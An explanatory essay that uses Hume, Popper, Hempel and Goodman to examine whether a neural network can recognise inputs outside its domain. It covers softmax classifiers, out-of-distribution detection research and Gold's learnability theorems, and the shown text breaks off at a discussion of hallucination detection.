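# Deductive knowledge and statistical learning: can a neural network tell what lies outside its domain?

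## What separates deductive knowledge from patterns learned from examples?

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the program on examples, comparing its output with the desired output, and adjusting the weights slightly each time to narrow the gap. Such programs sort photographs, read X-rays, transcribe speech and write text, and each eventually meets an input that its makers never meant it to handle. Some critics, most directly Lars Holmberg of Malmö University, argue that a network cannot recognise that such an input is outside its domain without a person's help. They say the network has learned patterns from examples but has no theory that would imply the limits of its subject.

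That argument depends on the distinction between deduction and induction, which is much older than computers. It also depends on a distinction drawn in statistics between the cases a system is meant to handle and the cases it learned from. People in the field often blur this second distinction.

### Deduction, induction and a zebra

Deduction is inference in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, the premise "every zebra is striped and horse-like" implies that if the animal at the waterhole is a zebra, it has stripes, and that if it has no stripes, it is not a zebra. The premise covers every zebra, including those nobody has photographed and those not yet born. It also rules out many things that nobody had in mind when writing it. A brown horse is not a zebra because it has no stripes, and a deckchair is not a zebra because it is not horse-like.

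The premise that every zebra is striped and horse-like does not imply that everything striped and horse-like is a zebra. A pony with painted stripes has both features but is still a pony. Inferring that an animal is a zebra from these features would require a full definition, of the form "a thing is a zebra if and only if...". The validity of an inference also does not guarantee that its premise is true. If a zebra foal is born without stripes, the premise leads by valid deduction to the false conclusion that the foal is not a zebra.

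*Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2023) illustrates the difference with zebras. A person can explain the concept of a zebra through the simpler concepts "horse-like" and "striped", while a neural network learns to separate zebras from horses using labelled images. After training on 10,000 photographs, the network contains weights that fit those examples and turn a photograph's pixels into a score for each label, but it contains no sentence about zebras. Trusting its label for a new photograph is an induction, an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Such an inference can fail even when every premise is true, so the new label may be wrong even if all 10,000 training labels are correct.

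Dictionaries often define induction more narrowly, as the step from particular instances to a general law. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls that definition outdated. The classifier is a good reason to agree, because it goes from old photographs to a new one without anyone having to state a law.

### Hume's problem and Popper's reply

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, part of a book published in 1748, the Scottish philosopher David Hume questioned the step from past examples to new ones. The bread he had eaten before had nourished him, and he expected the next loaf of the same colour and consistency to nourish him too. These are two different propositions, and Hume asked what reasoning leads from the first to the second.

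Leah Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* sets out Hume's argument in numbered steps. Inductive inference presupposes what she calls the Uniformity Principle, that unobserved instances resemble observed ones and that nature continues as before. Any argument for that principle would have to be one of two kinds.

- It could be demonstrative, which for Hume means that denying the conclusion is a contradiction. But there is no contradiction in supposing that nature changes course. Hume imagines a body that falls from the clouds, looks in every way like snow, and tastes of salt or burns like fire.
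- It could be probable, by which he means drawn from experience. But every argument from experience already takes for granted that the future will be like the past, so this one would go in a circle.

Hence no argument supports the principle, and no chain of reasoning shows that the new loaf will nourish us as the old ones did. Hume still thought that such expectations mostly turn out well, but he attributed them to habit rather than reason.

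Hume observed that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. Resemblance alone is weak evidence that two things share a given property, because things resemble each other in countless respects and only some of those are relevant to that property. The same problem arises in machine learning, where two photographs can match in background, lighting and camera angle but show different animals.

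One response to Hume is that even if no argument can show that the next loaf will nourish, one might still show that it very probably will. Henderson describes several attempts at this. Karl Popper, in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, thought no such attempt could succeed, because assigning a probability to the conclusion requires a principle to justify it, that principle needs its own justification, and so on without end.

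Popper himself gave up induction altogether but kept the laws. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black one refutes it by deduction. If all swans are white, then this swan is white; it is not, so the general statement is false. Observations can therefore contradict a universal statement but never prove it. Popper made falsifiability his criterion for an empirical claim: the claim must rule out some possible observation, which would refute it if it occurred. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because no weather could contradict it.

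The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* restates the idea as one of prohibition: "All As are X" amounts to "No A is not-X". So "every zebra is striped" forbids stripeless zebras, and that is what makes it testable. A theory that survives severe tests earns what Popper called corroboration. People may go on using it until something refutes it, but on his account the survival does not make it true, or even probable. (Scientists in practice seldom drop a theory over one awkward observation, which may itself be mistaken.)

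Deductive knowledge is no more certain than its premises, which matters when comparing it with what neural networks learn. The zebra premise is a claim about the world. Somebody arrived at it either by looking at zebras, in which case Hume's problem applies to it in full, or by conjecture, in which case it stands only until someone finds a counterexample. The premise is useful because it is explicit, covers cases nobody has seen, and commits whoever holds it to definite predictions that can turn out false.

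### Explanation by law, explanation by statistics

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim (1948) describe how such a premise helps explain why something happened. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside, so the column falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than glass does, and the column rises. This explanation combines statements about the circumstances (a glass tube, partly full of mercury, in hot water) with general laws (how glass and mercury expand, how slowly glass conducts heat). Together they entail that the column will drop and then rise.

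An explanation of this form goes by the name of deductive-nomological, from the Greek *nomos*, law. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on it:

1. The statement of the event must follow logically from the explaining statements.
2. The explaining statements must include at least one general law, and the derivation must need it.
3. They must be open to test by experiment or observation, at least in principle.
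4. They must be true.

The zebra example has this form. The law is that every zebra is striped, the circumstance is that this animal is a zebra, and it follows that this animal is striped. An argument can have the right form even when we don't yet know whether its statements are true. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, calls such an argument a potential explanation, a notion he and Oppenheim had defined in 1948.

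Hempel and Oppenheim also held that explanation and prediction share this structure and differ only in whether the event is already known. This makes such explanations attractive for a system that has to deal with new cases. Someone who can explain the thermometer's behaviour in this way could have predicted it, and can work out what would happen in a tube of another material without first collecting many readings from such tubes.

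Not every true generalisation can serve as the law in an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives two examples from Hempel. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, and it explains why a particular sample expanded. "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may be true, but being on the board doesn't explain why any of them is bald. Philosophers have never agreed on exactly what makes the difference, which is a problem for a theory of explanation that depends on laws.

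The same difference appears in training data. In an example that Holmberg and colleagues take from Wang and colleagues' work on explaining image classifiers, every stop sign in the training photographs stands on a pole. A network trained on them may treat the pole as necessary and miss a stop sign without one. "All stop signs stand on poles" is true of these photographs only by accident, like the baldness of the school board. A driver who has read the traffic code knows that a stop sign doesn't need a pole, but nothing in the photographs shows this.

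In addition to the deductive model above, Hempel proposed a second model of explanation, which he called inductive-statistical. For example, most people with a streptococcus infection who take penicillin recover. John Jones had the infection, took penicillin and recovered. The statistical law and the fact that Jones took the drug make his recovery highly probable but do not entail it, and for Hempel a high probability was enough to explain it. If the probability had been below one half, the same facts would not have explained his recovery.

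A valid deduction stays valid no matter what premises we add, but new information can undermine a statistical argument. If we learn that Jones's strain resists penicillin, the conclusion is no longer highly probable, although every earlier statement remains true. A classifier's answer is also open to this kind of revision. If 97 per cent of the photographs that a network labels "zebra" do show zebras, the label is a good reason to expect a zebra in a new photograph, but only until we learn that the photograph comes from a fancy-dress party. Holmberg and colleagues accordingly put the trained network where a law would stand in Hempel's scheme, and find that the deductive part of the explanation is missing.

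### How a classifier learns

In the standard textbook account of learning from examples, the learner works from a finite list of labelled examples. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates this with papayas. Each fruit is a point x, described by its colour and softness, with a label y, tasty or not tasty. The training data are the pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ). For photographs of animals, x is the grid of pixel values and y is the name of the animal.

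Take a network with three classes: zebra, horse and donkey. It multiplies and adds its way from the pixels, through layer after layer of weights, to three raw scores, one per class. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores z into positive numbers p that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 0.84 for zebra, 0.11 for horse and 0.04 for donkey (they don't add up to 1 because of rounding). Training the network requires a measure of how wrong these numbers are, called the loss. For classification, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the number given to the correct class. If the photograph does show a zebra, the loss is –ln 0.84, or about 0.17. If it shows a horse, the network has made a confident mistake, and the loss is much larger, –ln 0.11, or about 2.2.

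The training procedure then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. With softmax and this loss, the slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is the softmax number minus the target, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. For the horse photograph, the slopes are 0.84 for zebra, −0.89 for horse and 0.04 for donkey, so the adjustment strongly lowers the zebra score, strongly raises the horse score and barely changes the donkey score. After many passes over all the photographs, the weights settle into values that fit the labels. Language models are trained the same way in their first stage, with the next fragment of text as the label and a fixed vocabulary of fragments as the classes.

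Softmax produces numbers that sum to one over a fixed list of classes, whatever the picture. Suppose the three-class network is shown a sofa and its raw scores are 1.0, 0.2 and –0.5. Softmax converts these to 0.60 for zebra, 0.27 for horse and 0.13 for donkey. The list doesn't include "none of these", though a designer can add a class called "other". The network then learns that class only from the examples the designer thought to supply.

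The second property of softmax is that adding the same amount to every raw score doesn't change the output. Raw scores of –6, –8 and –9 give exactly the same output as 4, 2 and 1, so softmax preserves the differences between scores but discards their overall level. Its outputs have the form of probabilities, but only testing can show whether pictures given 0.84 for zebra are zebras 84 per cent of the time.

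A network's scores follow deductively from its weights and the input pixels, and a person could work out the arithmetic by hand. But this deduction only shows that, for example, the network's score for zebra is 0.84. Concluding from that score that the image shows a zebra is an inductive step.

### What a low test error warrants

A network with enough weights can fit its training photographs almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Developers therefore hold back some labelled photographs as test data and count the network's mistakes on those. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia state that the error on the test data is what matters.

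That count is meaningful only if the test cases are suitably related to the cases that come later. The usual assumption is that all cases, in training, testing and use, are independent draws from the same probability distribution (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). Draws from a deck of cards satisfy this if each card is put back and the deck is shuffled before the next draw. If the card is kept out, the draws are not independent, because the first affects the second. Another set of slides from UBC gives the example of a food diary, in which each row records what a person ate on one day and whether they fell ill. The diary violates the assumption because today's illness may come from yesterday's meal, and because eating habits change over time. According to the slides, the assumption rarely holds in practice, but people make it because, if it holds, patterns in the training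 examples will probably recur in the test examples.

When test cases are drawn independently from the distribution of interest, an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance that the measured error rate is far from the true one. With n test cases, the chance that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(–2nε²). For 10,000 test photographs and a margin of 1.4 percentage points, this bound is about 4 per cent. So if the network mislabels 3 per cent of the test photographs, and nobody used those photographs to build or choose it, one may be fairly confident that its error rate over the whole distribution is below 4.4 per cent.

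This argument is a deduction whose conclusion is only that something is probable, a kind that Hume's problem seemed to leave room for. The guarantee is a theorem, but it assumes that future cases come from the same distribution. All the inductive risk lies in that premise, which is a modern version of the Uniformity Principle and which no theorem establishes. The fact that past photographs came from the distribution doesn't prove that the next ones will, for the reason Hume gave.

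Even if future photographs come from the same distribution as the test photographs, the guarantee covers only the average error. If one photograph in a thousand shows a foal lying down, the network could get every such foal wrong and add only a tenth of a percentage point to its error. If the distribution can change, there is no guarantee at all. If future inputs came only from the 3 per cent of photographs that the network mislabels, its error rate would be 100 per cent, even though the network had not changed and the test result was correct.

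### The domain and the training distribution

The last few paragraphs were about the distribution that the examples came from. This distribution is different from the system's purpose, and using one word for both causes much confusion.

The domain of a system is the set of cases it is meant to handle, which people determine when they decide its purpose. (Textbooks sometimes use "domain" differently. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call any possible input a "domain point".) The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples are assumed to have come. It depends on how the data was collected. For photographs, this includes who took them, where, with what camera, and which ones ended up in the collection. An input is out-of-domain if it falls outside the system's domain, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a distribution other than the training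 distribution. Many research papers write "out-of-distribution" when they mean "out-of-domain". This often does no harm, because an input can be both, as when a zebra classifier is shown a sofa.

An input can belong to a system's domain without resembling its training data, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a stop sign without a pole is in the domain of any system that reads road signs, because drivers still have to stop at it. But if all the training photographs showed signs on poles, it is unlike anything in the training data.

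For the reverse case, suppose a game reserve wants to count its wild zebras with automatic cameras, and trains a network on web pictures that people have tagged "zebra". Some of those pictures show plush toys. If a visitor drops a plush zebra in front of a camera, the resulting picture is typical of the training distribution, which contains many similar pictures labeled "zebra". But the reserve doesn't want to count toys, and recognizing that requires knowing what the count is for.

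An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input and flags it as outside the training distribution when the score passes a threshold. Even a detector that did this perfectly would flag the stop sign, which the system ought to handle, but not the toy.

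## Why should a network be unable to find the border of its own domain?

A detector that flags the wrong inputs may simply need a better score or a better threshold. Holmberg (2022), in *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, argues that the difficulty lies deeper, in the way a network acquires its knowledge. The argument takes up a few paragraphs of a paper that is mainly about tools for explaining networks' decisions. Its steps are:

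1. Training forms the network from data and labels. Nobody first chooses a formula or procedure because it suits the subject.
2. The network therefore contains no theory of how the kinds of thing it names relate to one another.
3. Without such a theory there is no model in the deductive-nomological sense, meaning a description of the subject from which predictions follow and which a failed prediction would refute.
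4. Without such a model, the network cannot work out where its domain ends. It cannot recognise outside data without human help, and its scores reflect only some similarity to the classes it already has.

Falling objects illustrate the knowledge of assumptions that a network is said to lack. A stone dropped from a height of h metres reaches the ground after t = √(2h/g) seconds, where g is about 9.8. The formula follows from Newton's laws if gravity is the only force at work. Anyone who knows the derivation can tell that the formula will fail for a feather in air, without dropping one. A network trained on the heights and fall times of 10,000 stones might predict the next stone's fall time just as well as the formula. But if someone entered the height of a feather, the network would return the time for a stone, because nothing in its weights represents the assumption that air barely slows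 the fall.

Holmberg bases his demand for a theory on Hume's argument about induction. If nothing justifies the Uniformity Principle, a scientific explanation has to rest on something other than induction. Holmberg adds, in Popper's terms, that a system is indistinguishable from pseudoscience if nobody can falsify it or explain its decisions scientifically.

### What a trained network has in place of a theory

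Holmberg and colleagues describe the gap with Overton's 2012 scheme for scientific explanations, whose five levels are theory, model, kinds, entities and data. A theory justifies a model, which relates kinds of things to each other. Entities are the particular members of a kind, and data are what people record about them.

| Level | Falling stones | Zebra classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Newton's laws | none |
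| Model | the formula for the fall time | none (the trained weights stand in its place) |
| Kind | "freely falling body" | "zebra", "horse" |
| Entity | this stone | this zebra |
| Data | measured heights and times | pixel values |

A zebra classifier connects kinds with data. A network could also connect entities with data if it learned to tell individual zebras apart by a scar or a blurred stripe, but the top two rows would still be empty. Holmberg and colleagues looked at nine papers on extracting human concepts from trained networks and found none that connected a theory with data. Two of the nine did build something like a model. One derived logical rules about where eyes, nose and mouth sit in a face, and the other a decision tree that could be used to explain why a picture shows a coast and not a mountain. But the rules and the tree describe how a network decides, and may be wrong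 about faces and coasts.

The way a classifier is trained gives some support to the claim that it lacks a theory relating its kinds. The usual loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct class, so the loss for a horse photograph is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "zebra" or to "teapot". The network can therefore learn that horses are closer to zebras than to teapots only from the pictures, and what it learns may not match human concepts. In one of the reviewed papers, calm, wavy and shiny ocean water came out as three separate concepts, with nothing to mark them as varieties of ocean.

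Designers also shape the network, which qualifies the claim that training forms it from data and labels. Holmberg bases that claim on Kurt Hornik's 1991 theorem that a large enough network can approximate practically any continuous function. But the theorem concerns what some setting of the weights could represent, and designers influence which setting training reaches. Many image networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture, so the filters respond to a striped flank in the same way wherever it appears. Designers also train on mirrored copies of photographs because they know that a mirrored zebra is still a zebra. Holmberg allows for this and calls such contributions "knowledge priors". They are facts about pictures in general, not about what a zebra is, so the rest of the argument still holds.

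### Ten people, a horse and a top hat

Holmberg's paper also reports a case study using ResNet50, a 2016 network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Ten people looked at photographs of animals and headgear, each shown with the network's label. They could also call up several explanation tools, which used different methods to shade in green the areas that had counted most towards the label, and they chose the tools they found useful. Holmberg told them to expect animals or headgear, but not which classes the network had.

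The participants judged the labels correct in 60 per cent of 64 assessments of animal pictures and 55 per cent of 115 assessments of headgear. The network labelled a horse "great dane". Two participants used the shading to look for the reason and concluded that horses must be missing from the network's classes. The network also labelled a top hat "cowboy hat", with a score of 51 per cent, and a stormtrooper's helmet from *Star Wars* "crash helmet". Some participants accepted the "crash helmet" label because the two helmets look alike, and one participant reasoned that both probably protect the head.

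These are familiar errors. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) analyses the mistakes that strong classifiers still make on ImageNet. In one category of mistake, a classifier gives an object that has no ImageNet class the label of a similar class. For example, it labels a chinchilla "hamster".

The case study cannot show how often such errors happen. Holmberg mixed easy pictures with hard ones and deliberately included some for which the network's score was around 50 per cent, so the figures of 60 and 55 per cent are not accuracy rates. He also did not compare the network's scores for outsiders with its scores for insiders, which a test of the border argument would require. He measured which tools people liked, which is different from whether they reached correct conclusions with them. In the animal study, the two favourites received 38 and 35 per cent of the choices; an even split among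 the four tools would have given each 25 per cent. Eight of the ten participants were bachelor's students. Holmberg concludes only that people perceived some tools as better than others for these images.

Newer models are also less limited to a fixed list of classes. CLIP, for example, matches pictures with written descriptions, so a user can add a class such as "horse" or "top hat" by typing it, but still has to think of it first.

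### Was the horse an outsider?

Holmberg writes that the network could not have classified the horse correctly because ImageNet has no class "horse". ImageNet's official list, *browse synsets*, includes "sorrel" but not "horse". ImageNet took its classes and their numbers from WordNet, a lexical database of English. DanNet, a Danish counterpart with links to WordNet, defines the entry with sorrel's number, 02389026, as a horse of a brownish orange to light brown colour.

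Whether the horse was outside the network's domain therefore depends on how one describes the classes. Judging by the labels alone, no class covers horses in general. By the dictionary definition, a light brown horse is a sorrel, so "great dane" was an ordinary mistake within the domain, while a black horse belongs to no class. However, the network learned from photographs that people had filed under "sorrel", and these may match neither description. For *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), an expert relabelled the pictures in four classes of the weasel family. "Mink" was the only class in which more than half of the original labels were correct, and some of the misfiled pictures showed animals that belong to no ImageNet class.

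The two participants who decided that horses were missing had never seen the list. Their guess was sensible given the evidence, but it may have been wrong, depending on the horse's colour. Holmberg, too, counts six headgear classes, although ImageNet also lists football helmet, bearskin, mortarboard and pickelhaube. So the people who helped in this study had no complete description of the border, and they did not deduce it from a theory of animals or hats.

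The top hat is a clearer case because nothing on the list covers it, but its score would not have revealed this. The Komodo dragon is on the list, yet the network labelled a slightly blurred photograph of one as a snake, with a score of 24 per cent. Rejecting images with low scores would have excluded the Komodo dragon before the top hat. Two pictures from a hand-picked set don't establish a general result, but they show why a class score does not mark the border of the domain.

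### Examples fit more than one border

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), gives a reason to doubt that even many examples can reveal the border without a theory. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for every emerald that nobody examines before that date.

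Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" needs a date: a thing is green if it is examined before the date and grue, or not so examined and bleen. Goodman's own solution appealed to our habits rather than to facts about emeralds. He held that we rely on "green" because people have used it so often in past predictions.

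The same problem can arise with a camera in a game reserve. Suppose all the training photographs were taken during the day. The labels fit the rule "zebra if it shows a zebra" and the rule "zebra if it shows a zebra by day or anything horse-shaped by night" equally well. A network could easily end up with something like the second rule, contrived as it sounds, because stripes are hard to see in the dark.

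Many borders can fit the same training examples, even in a toy case. Four yes-or-no features (striped, horse-like, alive, wild) give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and a border is any choice of which combinations count as inside. If the training examples cover six combinations, each of the other ten could fall inside or outside, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 borders agree with every example. If a plush zebra (striped, horse-like, neither alive nor wild) is one of the uncovered combinations, exactly half of those borders include it. Ten thousand more photographs of the same six combinations would leave the number at 1,024. This is what Holmberg and colleagues mean when they write that more data cannot solve the problem of induction. Data covering other combinations would help, but somebody has to know which combinations to look for.

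*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that a network's perfect behaviour wherever the training distribution produces examples need not constrain its behaviour elsewhere. Some further assumption has to connect the two regions, and the theory must make that assumption explicit. Mathematicians have also proved formal impossibility results for versions of the problem.

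Goodman's riddle applies to theories as well as to networks. All the zebras anyone has seen fit both "every zebra is striped" and "every zebra is striped until 2030 and spotted afterwards". Whoever adopts the first theory does so for reasons beyond the observations. Similarly, the training examples alone don't determine where a network draws its border. The designers' choices and the training procedure favour some borders over others.

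### No signal, or no guarantee?

Holmberg writes that outside data "cannot be identified as external by a neural network". This could mean that nothing a network computes gives any usable sign that an input comes from outside its domain (the strong claim), or that such signs may exist but nothing guarantees they will appear for the next outside input (the weak claim).

The strong claim doesn't follow from Holmberg's premises, because lacking a theory doesn't rule out recognising what lies outside the domain. Nobody can deduce the border from a network that has no theory, but there may be other evidence of it. A person who knows no physics can still see that a feather is unlike any stone they have dropped. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) points to methods that do something similar by storing individual examples and comparing each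 new case with them. To use one on photographs, a designer turns every picture into a list of numbers, measures the distance from the new picture to the nearest stored ones, and flags the picture if the distance is too large. A sofa may well end up far from every zebra, even though the method uses no theory of either. However, Ilievski and colleagues stress that the method depends heavily on which numbers represent a picture.

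An ordinary classifier can also produce such a signal, although training does not aim at one. Write p(y|x) for the probability of a label y given a picture x, and p(x) for how common such pictures are. The probability of meeting the picture and the label together is

p(x, y) = p(y|x) · p(x)

A classifier estimates only p(y|x), the probability of a label given the input, and not p(x), the probability of the input itself. It may give "zebra" a probability of 0.84 both for a very common kind of picture and for a kind that turns up once in a billion. Its raw scores or inner layers can still contain information about p(x), which detectors are designed to find.

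Networks can detect some inputs from outside their domain. *In or Out?* (2023) examined collections of supposedly out-of-domain pictures that researchers had used to test ImageNet classifiers, and found that they contained ImageNet objects. Detectors had been marked wrong for correctly accepting those pictures. Without them, many detectors worked better than people had thought, which counts against the strong claim that a network cannot find the border at all. Yet many combinations of detector and classifier failed even simple tests, as one would expect from a signal that comes without a guarantee. The replacement collection, NINCO, has 5,879 pictures from 64 out-of-domain classes. People had to decide what lay outside the domain before they could measure how well detectors recognized it. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), NINCO's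 makers inspected every picture by hand to make sure that it showed no ImageNet object.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give one reason the guarantee is missing. Many detectors measure the classifier's uncertainty, but a classifier can be uncertain about an insider, such as a zebra half hidden by a bush, and certain about an outsider. Other detectors measure distance from the training examples, as the method with stored pictures does, but a rare insider can be further away than a common outsider. Li and colleagues argue that the resulting errors are irreducible, and that larger networks and more data don't remove the mismatch between what these detectors measure and whether an input belongs to the domain. They add that models that estimate p(x) directly have fundamental limitations of their own.

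The signal may even disappear during training. If every training picture shows colon tissue, no label depends on the features that distinguish colon tissue from handwritten digits, so the network can fit all its labels without representing those features, however obvious the difference seems. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) describes this failure in networks trained on a single kind of image. It scores unfamiliar images of that kind separately from images of other kinds, and reports that networks can fail to reject images of other kinds, including some from fairly similar fields.

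### A border in the data or a border in the purpose

Holmberg uses "out of distribution" for data that are not part of the intended target domain. That definition merges the training distribution with the domain, although the stop sign without a pole and the plush zebra show that they differ. The argument therefore slides from premises about the training distribution, namely induction and i.i.d. data, to a conclusion about the domain. The conclusion is right in one respect, but for a simpler reason than the lack of a theory. Somebody has to decide what the domain includes and tell the system. A complete theory of zebras would imply that a plush toy isn't a zebra, but it would not settle whether the game reserve's network should count a dead zebra, or one that has wandered in from the neighbouring park.

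Researchers on detection have reached much the same view. Ahmed (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, holds that detecting anomalies is meaningful only once the context has fixed which features matter. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) concludes that only the application can determine whether an input belongs to a new class or shows a known class in a new setting. A survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), found that most work takes "out-of-distribution" to mean new classes, although some also covers changed conditions. According to the survey, any change of environment is a good reason for a program that plays one particular game to refuse an input, but it usually isn't for a bird classifier. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (2023) therefore replaces the training distribution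 with an "intended distribution", which for sitting birds includes birds on trees, on snow and on water, whatever the background in the training photographs. Holmberg's dissertation, *Neural networks in context*, lists "true-to-the-domain" and "out-of-distribution" as separate terms.

A designer could try to put the purpose into the data by adding a class called "none of these" and filling it with pictures of sofas, deckchairs and plush toys. The trained network would then correctly label some pictures from outside its domain without supervision. This is a counterexample to Holmberg's conclusion if "without human help" means without help during use. If the phrase also covers help during design, the conclusion holds, but it then applies to everything the network does, including identifying a zebra, which it learned to do from labelled pictures.

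Adding a "none of these" class does not guarantee that the network will recognize outsiders. The class covers everything except a few animals, and many different borders would fit any set of examples. The network may learn that plush zebras are outsiders and still accept a zebra painted on the side of a bus. Li and colleagues similarly argue that outlier exposure, a related technique in which designers train the network on sample outsiders, does not correct the mismatch between what these detectors measure and what makes an input an outsider.

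### People learn from examples too

Most people learnt the word "zebra" from examples, not from a definition. A child sees one at the zoo and two more in picture books, and an adult says the word each time. According to Ilievski and colleagues, people who have learnt a concept robustly recognise inputs that fall outside it. If they are right, learning from examples does not in itself make it impossible to recognise outsiders.

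Ilievski and colleagues explain the difference by people's prior knowledge. Through evolution, experience or both, humans have strong expectations about how physical things and other people behave, often in terms of cause and effect. A child who sees a plush zebra already knows about toys and shops, and knows that toy animals don't breathe. Statistical learners mostly work from correlations, and Ilievski and colleagues see no reason to expect them to generalise beyond the range of what they have observed. This partly supports Holmberg, since knowledge of causes is close to what he means by a theory. But much of this knowledge is unspoken, and nobody deduces the limits of "zebra" from it. Networks don't necessarily lack such knowledge either. A network trained on a wide range of material starts a new task with more than the examples for that task, and large language models do handle tasks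 that look unlike their training. Ilievski and colleagues accept this but say there is still no theory of when it will work.

The borders of human categories aren't fixed either. Ilievski and colleagues cite experiments by the linguist William Labov, in which people called the same vessel a cup, a bowl or a vase depending on whether the context suggested soup or flowers. People also stretch categories too far, and the paper gives stereotyping as an example. Human categorization comes without the kind of guarantee that networks also lack.

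Even experts with a theory can put an outsider in the wrong class. In 1901 the British zoologist Philip Sclater received pieces of striped skin from the Congo and named the animal *Equus johnstoni*, placing it in the genus of horses and zebras. The stripes fitted a class he already knew. Later that year a complete skin and two skulls reached London, and the skulls showed that the animal, the okapi, was a relative of the giraffe. The people who corrected the classification knew that skulls were worth examining and could recognise the features of a giraffe skull.

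## What has been proved about telling members from non-members?

Suppose a game reserve trains a network on 10,000 photographs of its zebras, all of them striped, and a camera then records a spotted, horse-like animal. The reserve may always have had a few spotted zebras that were never photographed, in which case its zebra count should include this one. Or the animal may belong to another species and have escaped from a collector, in which case the count should leave it out. The photographs and the training procedure are the same in both cases, so they produce the same network, which classifies the animal the same way. That classification is wrong in one of the two cases.

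Randomness doesn't remove the problem. If training produces a network that accepts the animal with probability p, the chance of an error is 1 − p in the world where the animal is a native zebra and p in the world where it escaped. At least one of these chances is 50 per cent or more.

Most impossibility proofs on this subject share this step. It applies to any learner, meaning any procedure that turns examples into verdicts, so it holds for people as well as neural networks. Someone who knows that the reserve has no spotted zebras can avoid the problem, because that knowledge rules out one of the worlds and settles the answer. The theorems differ in which worlds they allow, how many examples the learner receives and what counts as success.

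### Learning a set from its members

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could work out a language from example sentences alone. A language here is a set of strings, so the mathematics covers any set of cases, including a system's domain. An opponent picks a set from a collection the learner knows and presents the set's members one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, as long as every member eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses which set the opponent picked. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. The learner has unlimited computing power and doesn't need to know when it has reached the right answer.

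Even on these generous terms, some simple collections defeat every learner. Take the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive whole numbers. The opponent proceeds as follows:

1. Present 1, again and again. The set may be {1}, so a successful learner must at some point guess {1}.
2. As soon as it does, present 2, again and again. Everything so far fits {1, 2}, so the learner must at some point guess {1, 2}.
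3. Then move on to 3, and continue in the same way for ever.

If the learner ever fails to make the required guess, the opponent keeps repeating the same number, and the learner fails on a finite set. If it makes every required guess, the opponent eventually presents every positive whole number, but the learner's guess keeps changing and never settles on that infinite set. Gold's theorem extends this to any collection that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set.

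The difficulty comes from guesses that are too large. If the learner guesses {1, 2}, seeing a 3 refutes the guess. But if it guesses "all positive whole numbers" and the true set is {1, 2}, no member of {1, 2} will contradict it. This is Popper's asymmetry again, because members of the true set can show that a guess leaves out a number but not that it includes numbers it shouldn't.

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which members alone are enough. Each set in the collection must have a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members such that no smaller set inside it, from the same collection, contains the whole group. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can guess that set without risk that the true set is a smaller one inside it. A learner that runs on a computer also needs a procedure for listing the tell-tales. In the example, the number 3 is a tell-tale for {1, 2,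 3}, because every set in the collection that contains 3 also contains 1 and 2. The infinite set has no tell-tale, because any finite group of its members has a largest number, say 500, and the set {1, 2, …, 500} contains the whole group. If we remove the infinite set from the collection, the learner can succeed by guessing "everything up to the largest number so far".

### Detecting false statements

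Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply this framework to hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce. Here the unknown set K contains all true statements, and G contains everything the model might output. A detector receives true statements one at a time, and can also check whether any statement belongs to G or to any of the candidate sets. It must decide whether G lies entirely within K, and it succeeds if its answer is right from some point on.

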